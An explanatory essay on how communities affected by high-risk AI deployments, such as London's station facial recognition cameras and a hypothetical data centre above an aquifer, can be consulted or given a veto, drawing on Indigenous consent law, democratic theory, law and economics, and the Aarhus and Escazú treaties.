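# Veto or consultation: how affected publics can decide on high-risk AI deployments

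## What consultation, consent and veto mean

Public participation in decisions about AI is the part ordinary people have in deciding whether, and on what terms, a government or company deploys an AI system. City planners, environmental lawyers and Indigenous peoples have fought over public participation for decades in disputes about housing, dams, mines and waste dumps, and most of the procedures for AI today descend from those disputes. These disputes and procedures all concern an affected public, which for AI means the people whose rights, safety, work or surroundings a deployment puts at stake, whether or not they ever use the system. A decision-maker can ignore these people, hear them and then do as it likes, or give them the power to refuse the deployment.

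A city might want to use live facial recognition in its railway stations. Cameras film everyone who passes, software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and an officer decides whether to speak to anyone the software matches. British Transport Police started a six-month pilot of this technology at selected London stations on 11 February 2026.

It is debatable whether the cameras are worth having. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the Metropolitan Police reported more than 170 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime there compared with the same months a year earlier, but this comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from that of other local changes. In the station pilot, the railway force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but got one false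 match and made no arrest directly from the technology, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Polling described by Jaffer (2026) in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* found that most Londoners have concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy.

### What residents can do

If the city only informs its residents, it tells them about the cameras without asking for their views. London's passengers are roughly in this position. The police publish each deployment on their website, put up signs, offer a QR code for feedback and leave a route around the cameras. Passengers can therefore keep out of view, but their choice to do so does not affect whether the cameras stay. Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for human rights researchers, lists lobbying, legal challenge and protest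 as options for people in this position. These can be powerful, since a court can halt a project, but residents must find the money and the legal grounds themselves, and the city does not have to answer them in the meantime.

Consultation is a procedure in which the decision-maker must hear the affected public but remains free to decide against it. Amnesty International expects authorities to do more than collect comments. They must enter a dialogue, respond to proposals, including proposals to drop the project, and give reasons for any they reject. This last requirement is close to what lawyers call due account, the duty to consider what the public said and to show in the reasons for the decision how much weight it carried. Residents can then challenge a decision if its reasons ignore their objection, but not merely because it went against them.

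Britain's consultation on facial recognition, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the station pilot began the day before it closed. Separate bodies made the two decisions, and a consultation about future law does not by itself oblige the police to wait for the outcome. By July, the government was still working out the details of a police reform bill with clearer rules, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. In August the police extended the pilot until November and took the cameras into the Underground, starting at Victoria, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, supported the move as a way to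 catch people wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime.

Under a consent requirement, the city may proceed only if a named group agrees, such as the councils of the districts around the stations or the residents in a ballot. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), asks for an explicit statement of agreement and regular chances to review and renew it. On those terms, residents could agree to six months of use at Victoria and nothing else.

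A veto is a group's legal power to stop a project by refusing it, whatever the decision-maker thinks. The group has to act to use a veto, so if residents say nothing, the cameras go ahead, whereas a consent requirement would block them. This difference matters a good deal where residents are busy, divided or badly organised. A lender or company can also adopt a consent requirement as its own policy and later drop it, but a veto is law, and its holder can go to court to enforce it.

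### Why lawyers keep consent and veto apart

In everyday speech, anyone whose agreement is necessary has a veto, but many specialists in Indigenous rights reject equating consent with a veto. Joffe (2018), in *"Veto" and "Consent"*, argues that "veto" suggests a complete and arbitrary power that a people could use against any project regardless of the facts, whereas consent belongs to a body of human rights law that balances rights against one another. Joffe still holds that consent includes a right to refuse, because a right to say yes would be absurd if a people could not say no to even the most damaging project.

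The Expert Mechanism makes a more tactical objection, that arguing about vetoes undermines the legitimacy of the consent standard. It describes refusal as often being part of a negotiation. A people may withhold consent temporarily because the process was defective or to win an amended proposal.

The two ideas differ when a government wants to proceed after a refusal. The Expert Mechanism says such a government is in a "legal grey area", where it can be challenged in court and the state bears the burden of proof. It cites as an example the Supreme Court of Canada's 2014 ruling in *Tsilhqot'in Nation*, on land to which an Indigenous people held title. Under that ruling, the government may proceed without consent only if it has met its duty to consult, pursues a compelling and substantial objective, does not substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land, and acts in a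 necessary and proportionate way. This is a consent requirement with an override, which is a higher authority's power to set a refusal aside under stated conditions.

Other rulings give a refusal much less force. In 2025 Canada's Federal Court quashed the approval of a nuclear waste site at Chalk River, Ontario, which the Kebaowek First Nation had challenged. Although the First Nation won, the court treated consent as a "right to a robust process" rather than a veto, as the law firm Fasken put it in its bulletin *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025). The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in October 2026, holding that the nuclear regulator had been right to follow the existing law on consultation, according to Mach's *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (2026). Kebaowek has turned to the Supreme Court of Canada, according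 to First Peoples Law's weekly digest (2026).

The distinction between consent and veto is sound in law but easy to abuse. "Consent is not a veto" can mean that a refusal can be overridden only for strong public reasons, which a court will check. It can also mean that a refusal counts as one more opinion, in which case the government has only consulted. The effect of a consent clause therefore depends on who can override a refusal, on what grounds, and who has to prove those grounds.

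### Arnstein's ladder

Officials were blurring these categories long before AI. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts what officials described as participation in American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, especially Model Cities, into eight rungs. The right-hand column applies these rungs to the station cameras.

| Rung | In the stations |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on an advisory board whose purpose is to endorse the cameras |
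| 2. Therapy | Officials hold sessions to cure residents of their worries |
| 3. Informing | Signs, leaflets and a web page |
| 4. Consultation | A survey or a public hearing |
| 5. Placation | A few hand-picked residents give advice, and the police judge it |
| 6. Partnership | A joint board sets the rules, and neither side can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto |
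| 8. Citizen control | A residents' body runs the system and negotiates with outsiders |

People gain power only on rungs 6, 7 and 8 of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein classed rungs 1 and 2 as non-participation and rungs 3 to 5 as tokenism, because people there may speak but cannot make anyone heed their views.

In Philadelphia, residents gained a share of power over the city's Model Cities plan. The city had written a grant application of more than 400 pages without them and then asked for their endorsement. They threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review the text, and replaced the section on participation with their own, which the city submitted word for word. Their organisation got five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own staff. It also got a limited veto, because no plan could go to the city council until the two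 sides had settled their differences through negotiation. Under federal law, the council kept the final veto. Of the first 75 Model Cities, only about fifteen reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, citizens had to make angry demands to get it.

AI projects mostly stay on the lower rungs. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. The essay also notes that people who helped to design an AI system may have no authority over what it becomes. This problem is sharper than with a housing plan because an AI system keeps changing after its launch, through new data, model updates and extension to new places. London's pilot, for example,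 spread to the Underground after six months. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities periodically re-commission such systems, so that the original approval does not last for ever.

### What counts as high-risk, and what there is to decide

An AI deployment is high-risk if putting the system, or the infrastructure it needs, into use could seriously harm people who did not choose it. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower legal definition. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), it covers stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The sensitive areas include employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

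Station cameras fall under both biometrics and law enforcement. The Act also bans police from matching faces live in public places, except for a short list of purposes, but it does not apply to British forces. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and to August 2028 for products.

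These categories describe uses of AI, but a public might want to decide about other things too. An AI application is a system used in a particular setting, like the cameras at Victoria. Its affected public is the people it watches, scores or sorts, and an authority can switch it off at one station and leave it running at another.

AI applications rely on data centres, buildings full of computers that train or run AI systems. The people who live around a data centre, its host community, may bear its noise and its demand for water and electricity without ever encountering the software. If they refuse the building, the software can run elsewhere. In August 2026, leaders of the Peskotomuhkati, an Indigenous people whose homeland straddles the Canada-US border, were worried about a proposed underwater AI data centre, according to a story listed in First Peoples Law's digest. No decision they make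 about that site would determine how the computers may be used.

When a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, that one decision puts the model into thousands of applications in many countries. The release has no single site, and nearly everyone may belong to the affected public. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

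### Three traditions to borrow from

Indigenous peoples have the strongest claim to refuse. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP) affirms, rests on their right to self-determination. Amnesty International notes that human rights bodies have applied the standard to other groups only recently and in specific circumstances, so the neighbours of a London station cannot simply invoke it.

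Environmental law has developed the right to a hearing. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which began in Europe, and the Escazú Agreement of 2018, for Latin America and the Caribbean, protect what lawyers call access rights: the rights to obtain environmental information, to participate in decisions, and to seek justice when a government denies either. The treaties don't give the public a general veto, but they do give people grounds for a legal complaint when a hearing is a sham.

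A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The lottery addresses a weakness of public hearings, where the people who turn up are rarely typical. Whoever convened the assembly usually keeps the power to decide.

### Telling whether anyone was constrained

All these procedures can be judged by whether the decision-maker would have acted differently without them. A procedure is a constraint if it leads to a stop, a change, a delay or a payment. In the stations, a stop means no cameras, a change might be a shorter watchlist, a delay might last until Parliament has legislated, and a payment might go to passengers whom officers wrongly detain. These outcomes are not worth the same to the public, since a payment can leave the danger unchanged.

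Counts of meetings and participants do not measure how much influence people have over a decision. Arnstein complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took brochures home or filled in questionnaires, so that citizens had merely "participated in participation". At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official told 300 mostly hostile residents that their presence was an example of participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Coming after a long history of similar exercises, the meeting made residents suspicious enough to demand control of the programme. People in the Hill neighbourhood set up a corporation, which won the power to prepare the entire Model Cities plan.

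In Denver, by contrast, planners thought that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their paychecks, and the planners replaced the education scheme with new credit institutions. This too was only consultation (rung 4), but it changed the plan. Because the ladder ranks procedures by the power they transfer, a procedure's rung is good evidence of what it can achieve when officials resist, but weaker evidence of what happened in a given case.

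The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the mechanism. Earlier drafts, internal papers and comparisons with similar places that had no such procedure all help, as does timing. The London police promised to delete the face data of people who triggered no alert, which is a real limit on the system. But they announced this along with the pilot, and data protection law may explain it, so it is not evidence that feedback from passengers constrained them.

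Counting refusals also misleads, because a veto can change a plan without being used. Police might want cameras at ten stations and a watchlist of everyone the courts are seeking, while residents would accept three stations and a list of violent offenders. After a consultation the police may install all ten, but a veto gives them reason to find out what residents will accept and to propose the three. Residents then raise no objection, so there is no refusal to count, although the veto removed seven stations from the plan. The Philadelphia rule similarly made officials bargain early, because they could not reach the council without a settlement. The Expert Mechanism also expects that withholding consent will persuade the other side that proceeding is too risky.

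An unused veto may also be worthless. Residents may never refuse because they do not know that they can, because the police have told them too little, or because they expect a minister to override them. There would also be no refusals on record if the veto worked by leading the police to change their plans in advance. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to compare what the police wanted before they had to consider a refusal with what they then proposed.

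## Deciding who is affected and whether they need a veto

Anyone designing a consultation or veto has to decide who holds the right before deciding how strong it should be, because a veto that works for 2,000 neighbours of a building may be unworkable for a million users of a service.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build an AI data centre above an aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock that supplies ten villages of 200 people each. The centre would be worth £10 million to a million customers elsewhere, or £10 each. It would cost the 2,000 villagers £6 million in noise and more expensive water, or £3,000 each. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), compares this pattern with trade liberalisation in the 1990s, when gains spread across a country obscured heavy losses in particular places.

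### Who holds the right

According to the all-affected principle in political theory, everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) traces this idea to the Roman private law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out a difficulty with the principle of affected interests: who is affected depends on what is decided, and what is decided depends on who takes part. If the company builds above the aquifer, the villagers are affected, and if it builds in another county they are not. Nobody can list the people affected until the decision is made, which is too late to invite them. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) quotes the result as "giving virtually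 everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts this worldwide franchise as an ideal but grants that it may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

Goodin also argues that including people with no interest in the outcome does no harm, because they will vote at random and cancel one another out. But each of the data centre's customers gains £10 and so has a small interest in voting yes, and they outnumber the villagers by 500 to one. In an equal vote, they would approve the centre even if every villager stood to lose a house.

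One obvious solution is to give people more influence if they have more at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, an essay on democratic theory, notes that some versions of the principle do this, while others give everyone an equal chance to take part. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, also notes that rights based on interests need not be equal. In the data centre case, however, the centre would still win if votes were weighted by money, because the customers have £10 million at stake and the villagers £6 million. The villagers would still bear the loss. Weighted votes would protect them from projects that do more harm than good, but not from projects that benefit others at their expense.

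Fung's version of the principle is better. It gives people influence over an organisation if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. Fung thinks the principle survives Goodin's circularity objection because boundaries can move. Two neighbouring towns can govern themselves separately while neither harms the other. If one plans a power plant whose toxins will drift across the border, the other town's residents gain a claim to influence the plan. Fung applies this to companies as well as governments, which matters here because a company chose the site. Influence can also take forms other than a vote.

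Warren argues that the interests that count are self-determination and self-development, roughly people's ability to run their own lives and develop their capacities. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to a say. Losing a water supply affects them far more than saving £10. Warren points out that governments already give people different entitlements according to need, such as school places for children and cancer treatment for people with cancer, while all citizens keep an equal vote. Villagers could similarly hold a special right over the data centre, while they and the customers vote as equals on the general law.

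The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people whom a law or policy coerces. For some AI systems, this clearly identifies who should have a say. If a welfare office scores benefit claimants for fraud and stops payments to those with high scores, the claimants are subject to the system, but taxpayers who save a little money are not.

But the villagers lose water to the data centre without being ordered to do anything, so the all-subjected principle gives them only the vote they already share with everyone else under the same planning law. If the aquifer extends under a national border, villagers on the other side don't even get that vote. Warren criticises the principle more generally for leaving out harms from markets, companies and foreign governments, which are often the harms people cannot control.

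For high-risk AI, it makes sense to count a person as affected if the system can coerce them or if the deployment puts their essential interests at risk. The decision-maker can draw a provisional boundary from the expected harms, publish it, hear claims from people it left out, and redraw it if the system later harms someone else. The company should not draw this boundary alone, since it could then choose who gets to oppose it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples wants Indigenous peoples to have a major role in establishing whether a project affects them, partly because they may notice harms that the state or developer has missed. Villagers may also know of risks that others have missed, such as which wells ran dry in the last drought.

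### How many people must agree

In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose how strong such a right should be. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person choosing a group's decision rule to minimize the sum of two costs. External costs are the harm the person expects from decisions that go against them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. Both depend on how many members must agree before the group can act.

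External costs fall as more members must agree to a decision. If any one member can act for the whole group, everyone is exposed to these costs. For example, people who can order repairs to their own street at shared expense will order too many. If everyone must agree, external costs fall to zero, because people will not agree to a loss without compensation.

Decision costs, by contrast, rise as more members must agree. Under a less demanding rule, if one member asks for too much, the others can seek agreement from someone else. Near unanimity, they have nobody else to turn to, so each member has a monopoly over their own consent, which the group needs, and can try to take the entire gain in return for it.

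The ten villages are choosing a rule for their joint decisions. The table gives invented figures for one village, in thousands of pounds.

| Villages that must agree | Cost of deciding | Expected harm, minor matters | Total, minor matters | Expected harm, vital matters | Total, vital matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90 | 95 | 900 | 905 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 700 | 710 |
| 8 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 400 | 420 |
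| 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The village does best if eight of the ten must agree on minor matters, such as the timetable of a shared bus, and all ten must agree on vital ones, such as rights to the aquifer, even though unanimity is four times as hard to reach. Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion about decisions that could take away established human or property rights. Their example is town planning rules under which an owner may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours to change how a plot is used.

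Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that agreement gets harder to reach as the group grows. A simple majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend the smallest unit that still contains the harm. For the data centre, this would be the ten villages together, since a single village covers only part of the aquifer and the county extends far beyond it.

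The model assumes that people choose the rule before they know whether they will be on the winning or the losing side, so they take seriously both the cost of reaching agreement and the harm a decision could do to them. A company with a planning application ready already knows which side it is on, and will give much more weight to the delay to its project than to the harm to the villagers. A legislature should therefore fix the rule before companies propose particular projects.

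### Permission or damages

The law could also let the company build without the villagers' agreement if it compensates them. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard terms for this choice. Under a property rule, a person who wants to take something you are entitled to must buy it at a price you accept, so you have a veto. Under a liability rule, they can take it if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets.

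Suppose one joint council holds a veto for all ten villages. The villagers lose £6 million if the centre is built, so they will accept any payment above that. The company can pay up to £10 million if its prices capture the customers' whole gain. Any payment in between leaves both sides better off, and at £8 million each side gains £2 million. Under a liability rule, the company pays £6 million and keeps the other £4 million, so the villagers break even. If the company only has to consult the villagers, it may pay nothing and leave them £6 million worse off. The company builds the centre in all three cases.

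Now suppose each village has its own veto. Each loses only £600,000, but each knows that the project cannot go ahead without it and asks for £1.5 million. The total comes to £15 million, so the company abandons a project that could have left everyone better off. This hold-out problem can arise even if five of the villages ask only for their actual loss. If the other five still ask for £1.5 million each, the total is £10.5 million, which is still too much.

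Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem with a proposed park on land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal plots. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, and each of the 100,000 people in the town nearby would pay $100 for the park. The park would therefore be worth $10 million to the town and cost $8 million. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. The plan can also fail if townspeople understate what the park is worth to them, in the hope that others will pay. A government can avoid both problems by buying the land compulsorily at a price it sets and taxing the town to pay for it.

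Official prices can be too low, however, because only the owner knows whether a demand for $12,000 is a bluff or reflects a deep attachment to the land. Calabresi and Melamed accept that compulsory purchase may grossly undervalue what attached owners lose. Similarly, if each village would really lose £1.5 million, the project would do £15 million of harm for £10 million of benefit, and the villages would be right to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell honest refusals from hold-outs, so a list of blocked projects is poor evidence that vetoes are wasteful.

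The usual rule of thumb, as Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* explains, is to require permission when a harm is hard to value and bargaining is easy, and to use damages when the harm is easier to value and bargaining is hard. AI deployments can fit neither case, because they may threaten things that are hard to value and also affect thousands of people, which makes bargaining hard. The law can do little to make the harm easier to value, but it can make bargaining easier by giving a single veto to one body instead of giving one to each of 2,000 villagers.

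### When the damage may be permanent

Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that pumping will draw salt water into the aquifer and ruin it for good, at a loss of £80 million. This risk adds an expected loss of £8 million to the ordinary harm of £6 million, for a total of £14 million, which is more than the centre is worth. But if the company has to pay only for the ordinary harm, it still expects a profit of £4 million, so it builds.

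| Rule | Ordinary harm only | With the risk to the aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, no payment | Built; villagers lose £6 million | Built; villagers lose £14 million on average |
| Damages fixed at £6 million | Built; villagers break even | Built; villagers lose £8 million on average |
| One veto for all ten villages | Built, for a price between £6 million and £10 million | Not built |
| Ten vetoes, each village asking £1.5 million | Not built | Not built |

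In principle, damages could stop the bad project too. If the company had to pay the full £80 million whenever the aquifer failed, its expected bill would be £14 million and it would not build. But the company may be able to pay only £20 million after a disaster. Its expected bill would then be £6 million plus 10 per cent of £20 million, or £8 million, and it would build. The damage might also appear decades later, when the company no longer exists or nobody can prove the cause. A regulator could avoid these problems by charging for the risk in advance or requiring insurance, if it understands the risk and is willing to make the company pay for it.

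With a veto, the villagers judge the risk for themselves. If the probability of losing the aquifer is *p*, their expected loss in millions of pounds is 6 + 80*p*, which exceeds the project's value of 10 when *p* is above 5 per cent. They need to know whether the risk is above or below 5 per cent, but they don't need an exact estimate. If the company knows that the risk is 10 per cent and persuades them that it is 2 per cent, they will think their expected loss is £7.6 million and may accept £8 million. A veto therefore protects them little unless the company has a duty to disclose what it knows about the risk.

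A veto also doesn't protect people who don't hold it. The villagers might take the company's money while a town downstream loses its water. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a landowner who sells to a polluter at the neighbours' expense. They argue that if the neighbours are too numerous to bargain and the harm clearly exceeds the benefit, the best rule may be to forbid the sale, which they call inalienability. Future residents are in a similar position because, as Goodin says, people who don't exist yet cannot vote. If a deployment mainly threatens people who don't hold the veto, legislators should restrict it rather than rely on local residents to block it.

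### Criteria for a veto

Proposals to make AI more democratic do not always specify which decisions the public should control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) deliberately leaves this open, but suggests some candidates, such as limits on relationships between people and AI and whether AI agents can be legal persons. The reasoning about aquifers and hold-outs gives more definite criteria for a veto.

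Affected people should have a veto only if the harm could be severe or irreversible. Otherwise the burden of reaching agreement is likely to outweigh the harm a veto prevents. If an authority can switch a system off and repair the harm it did, a strong consultation with a trial period may be enough.

The people affected should also form an identifiable group that can decide as one body. The villages can elect a joint council, and a welfare office has a list of its claimants. Nobody can tell whether a group has refused without knowing who belongs to it. This is a serious obstacle for systems that affect nearly everyone, such as frontier models.

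A veto is more useful when money cannot repair the harm. The Expert Mechanism's examples are injuries to human life, sacred sites and cultural practices, which may be impossible to value financially. Some irreversible harms can still be repaired with money. The villagers could lose the aquifer permanently and still get adequate water through a pipeline the company paid for, but no payment restores the years someone spent in prison because of a false match.

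The decision-maker's interests matter because they can bias its estimate of the harm. A council that will collect taxes from the data centre has a reason to underestimate the harm, and so does a police force that has already bought the cameras. A regulator with no stake in approval is easier to trust to set damages.

A history of ignored objections is evidence that consultation will fail again. IHRB reports that communities facing data centres are often consulted but rarely feel heard, because companies gather information from them without sharing power. This is a broad judgement from a short commentary that gives no count of cases. Anyone deciding on a particular site should check what residents there objected to before, how officials answered, and whether the predicted harm occurred.

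A veto is justified only if the harm is severe or irreversible, the affected group is identifiable, and damages or consultation would fail. They might fail because money cannot repair the harm, or because the decision-maker gains from approval or has ignored people before. If none of these reasons applies, an honest regulator can price the harm and charge the company for it.

On this test, the villages above the aquifer have a strong case for a veto if the council stands to gain from the centre. If the company moved to an old industrial site where the only harm was moderate noise, compensation and a proper consultation would be enough. Benefit claimants also have a fairly strong case for a veto over the fraud-scoring system, since losing a payment can mean losing a home, and the office saves money whenever it stops a payment. The case is weaker for London's station cameras, because passengers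 come from many places and most mistaken stops are brief. It would be stronger if the police used the cameras mainly against one community whose complaints they had dismissed before.

### Objections to a veto

Economists worry most about hold-outs. Giving the veto to a single body removes much of the problem, and so can requiring a minimum level of objection. Buchanan and Tullock describe towns in which owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property must object before they can block a change to the planning rules. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, because the others may not join the protest. But such a threshold can leave someone with an unusually large loss unprotected. If one of ten villages is right beside the cooling fans and the others hardly hear them, those nine may accept a payment that leaves the tenth much worse off. The people who share a veto should therefore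 face roughly similar harm, or the worst-affected village should have separate protection.

Another complaint is that a veto lets a minority rule, since the 2,000 villagers in the example can block something that a million people want. Goodin favours a worldwide vote, but he thinks democracies have good reason to require supermajorities for very large decisions and to protect entrenched minorities. A veto also gives the villagers less power than ruling would, because they can keep a data centre away from their aquifer but cannot make anyone else accept one.

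Robert Nozick attacks the all-affected principle with an example in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Fung replies that the principle should apply to organisations and not to intimate choices. Warren replies that other people's preferences should not override someone's essential interest in running their own life. If Warren is right, the example supports a veto in some cases, because the woman can refuse every suitor however many people would like her to accept.

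The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat people's failure to act together, when they could gain by doing so, as a loss in its own right. A refusal therefore harms people too, even if they are harder to see. Bargaining may not help them. If the company can collect only £5 million of the customers' £10 million gain, it cannot afford to pay the villagers £6 million, and a worthwhile project fails even though nobody has held out. A government could save the project by adding a little over £1 million on the customers' behalf.

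The loss also depends on the alternatives. If the company can build elsewhere for £1 million more, the villagers' refusal costs the customers £1 million rather than £10 million. But if the community at every possible site has a veto and uses it, the customers lose the whole benefit. If the project is a hospital system that would save lives, the patients also have essential interests at stake, so the neighbours' refusal should not automatically prevail, and an override exists for such conflicts.

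The last objection is that people may refuse out of ignorance. In the example, they might think the risk to the aquifer is 50 per cent when it is 1 per cent, and turn down a good project. Better information is part of the remedy, but companies do not always want to provide it. According to IHRB, technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep the energy and water data of individual data centres from affected communities, researchers and journalists. It would be unfair to withhold the figures from residents and then dismiss their refusal as uninformed. Residents should also have money to hire their own experts, since they have little reason to trust an assessment that the company paid for.

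*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common arguments for scepticism about democratising AI are misconceived, but concedes that democratisation may have drawbacks. A veto under the criteria above is much narrower than what Himmelreich opposes, because it gives one group power over one deployment. The group's members only have to judge whether they can accept what the system may do to them, not design it.

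### Can self-determination ground a veto for everyone?

Indigenous peoples' claim to refuse rests on rights rather than on this kind of calculation. The Expert Mechanism grounds free, prior and informed consent in the right to self-determination, by which peoples decide their own future and control their own resources, and in the right to be free from racial discrimination. Indigenous peoples made treaties with incoming governments for centuries, as one political community with another. But colonial powers used doctrines of conquest to deny that these peoples could own land. Consent is partly a way to restore the control they lost. It belongs to each people collectively, so individual members cannot give or withhold it on their own.

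The ten villages are not a people in this sense. They share an aquifer, but they have no separate legal order or treaties, and they already govern themselves through the state's elections and councils. If sharing a risk were enough for self-determination, every street along a new railway could claim it. The wider public also has a right to govern itself, and it could hardly do so if any group of neighbours could claim sovereignty over a nearby project.

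The difference matters when a government wants to override a refusal. The Expert Mechanism quotes James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur, who holds that commercial purposes, private gain and raising revenue are not valid reasons to limit Indigenous peoples' rights. If the aquifer lay under Indigenous land, the centre's £10 million value would not by itself justify building it. In the villages' case, a legislature could reasonably weigh that value against the harm.

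*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues on broader grounds that communities should have the power to shape the goals and limits of AI systems. It starts from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", a collective right of citizens to shape urban life, and appeals to democratic legitimacy, social justice, people's ability to form their own views, and the public's role in producing the data AI depends on. These are good reasons for the public to influence AI policy, but they apply to almost everyone, so they cannot show why the villagers, and not the million customers, should be able to refuse a particular data centre.

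Warren's idea of self-determination is more useful here because it concerns individuals' control over their own lives. It explains why someone who may lose their home or liberty has a stronger claim than someone who may save £10. But the claim weakens as the harm gets smaller, and it competes with the claims of others whose lives depend on the project. Legislators therefore have to create any veto for the general public, and they can limit it to certain harms or places. They should also give it a different name from Indigenous consent, because governments might otherwise treat Indigenous peoples as just another group of neighbours.

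Some of the reasoning behind Indigenous consent applies to other communities. The Expert Mechanism describes a sliding scale, on which a people's right to participate grows with a project's effect on its rights, and consent becomes necessary when the project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on its life or land. Other communities can reasonably ask for a similar scale. The argument from discrimination can also apply to them. Residents of a neighbourhood that has received more than its share of waste sites have good grounds to doubt that the majority will take their losses seriously next time, even though this history does not make them a self-governing people.

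## Running an enforceable consultation under the Aarhus and Escazú treaties

Many deployments will not meet the test for a veto, so the people they affect will have to rely on consultation. Two environmental treaties set out detailed rules for consultations that courts can enforce. The Aarhus Convention has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia (Day, *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*). The Escazú Agreement, which took effect in April 2021, had 17 parties four years later (United Nations, *Regional Agreement on Access to Information, Public Participation and Justice*, 2025) and 19 by May 2026 (Brathwaite, 2026).

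Neither treaty lets the public refuse a project. The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee, which examines complaints against governments, held in a Spanish case that the duty to take due account of comments does not give the public a veto, and that the people living near a project need not have the final say. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects this and many other findings on what each step of a consultation requires in practice.

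| Step | Aarhus Convention | Escazú Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Articles 4 and 6(6) | Articles 5 and 7(17) |
| Early notice, while all options are open | Article 6(2) and 6(4) | Article 7(4) and 7(6) |
| Time to comment | Article 6(3) and 6(7) | Article 7(5) and 7(7) |
| Due account | Article 6(8) | Article 7(7) |
| Published reasons | Article 6(9) | Article 7(8) |
| Review by a court | Article 9(2) to 9(4) | Article 8 |

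### From disclosure to published reasons

Suppose the company in the earlier example applies for a permit to build its data centre above the villagers' aquifer. The villagers need to know how much water the data centre would pump in a dry summer. Under both treaties, they can ask an authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority has one month to answer under Aarhus, or two if the request is large or complex, and 30 working days under Escazú, which it can extend by ten. Officials may withhold some commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

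Once the consultation opens, the authority must provide everything it holds that is relevant to the decision, and it cannot leave this to the company. Kazakhstan broke the Aarhus rules by publishing an assessment report only on the developer's website. Access must also be practical. In Spain, people had to travel 30 or 200 kilometres to read thousands of pages on two computers. They had one month to finish and could not copy the files to a disc. The committee found that Spain had failed to provide for effective participation.

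The public must be able to take part while all options are open. For the data centre, these include a different site, a different cooling system and not building it at all. The authority can prefer one option and promote it, but it must consider the alternatives that villagers propose and give reasons if it rejects them.

The authority must also be free to refuse the application. In a French case, the committee held that a legal power to refuse is not enough if authorities in that country hardly ever use it in comparable circumstances. Anyone judging a past consultation should therefore check how many similar applications the authority had refused.

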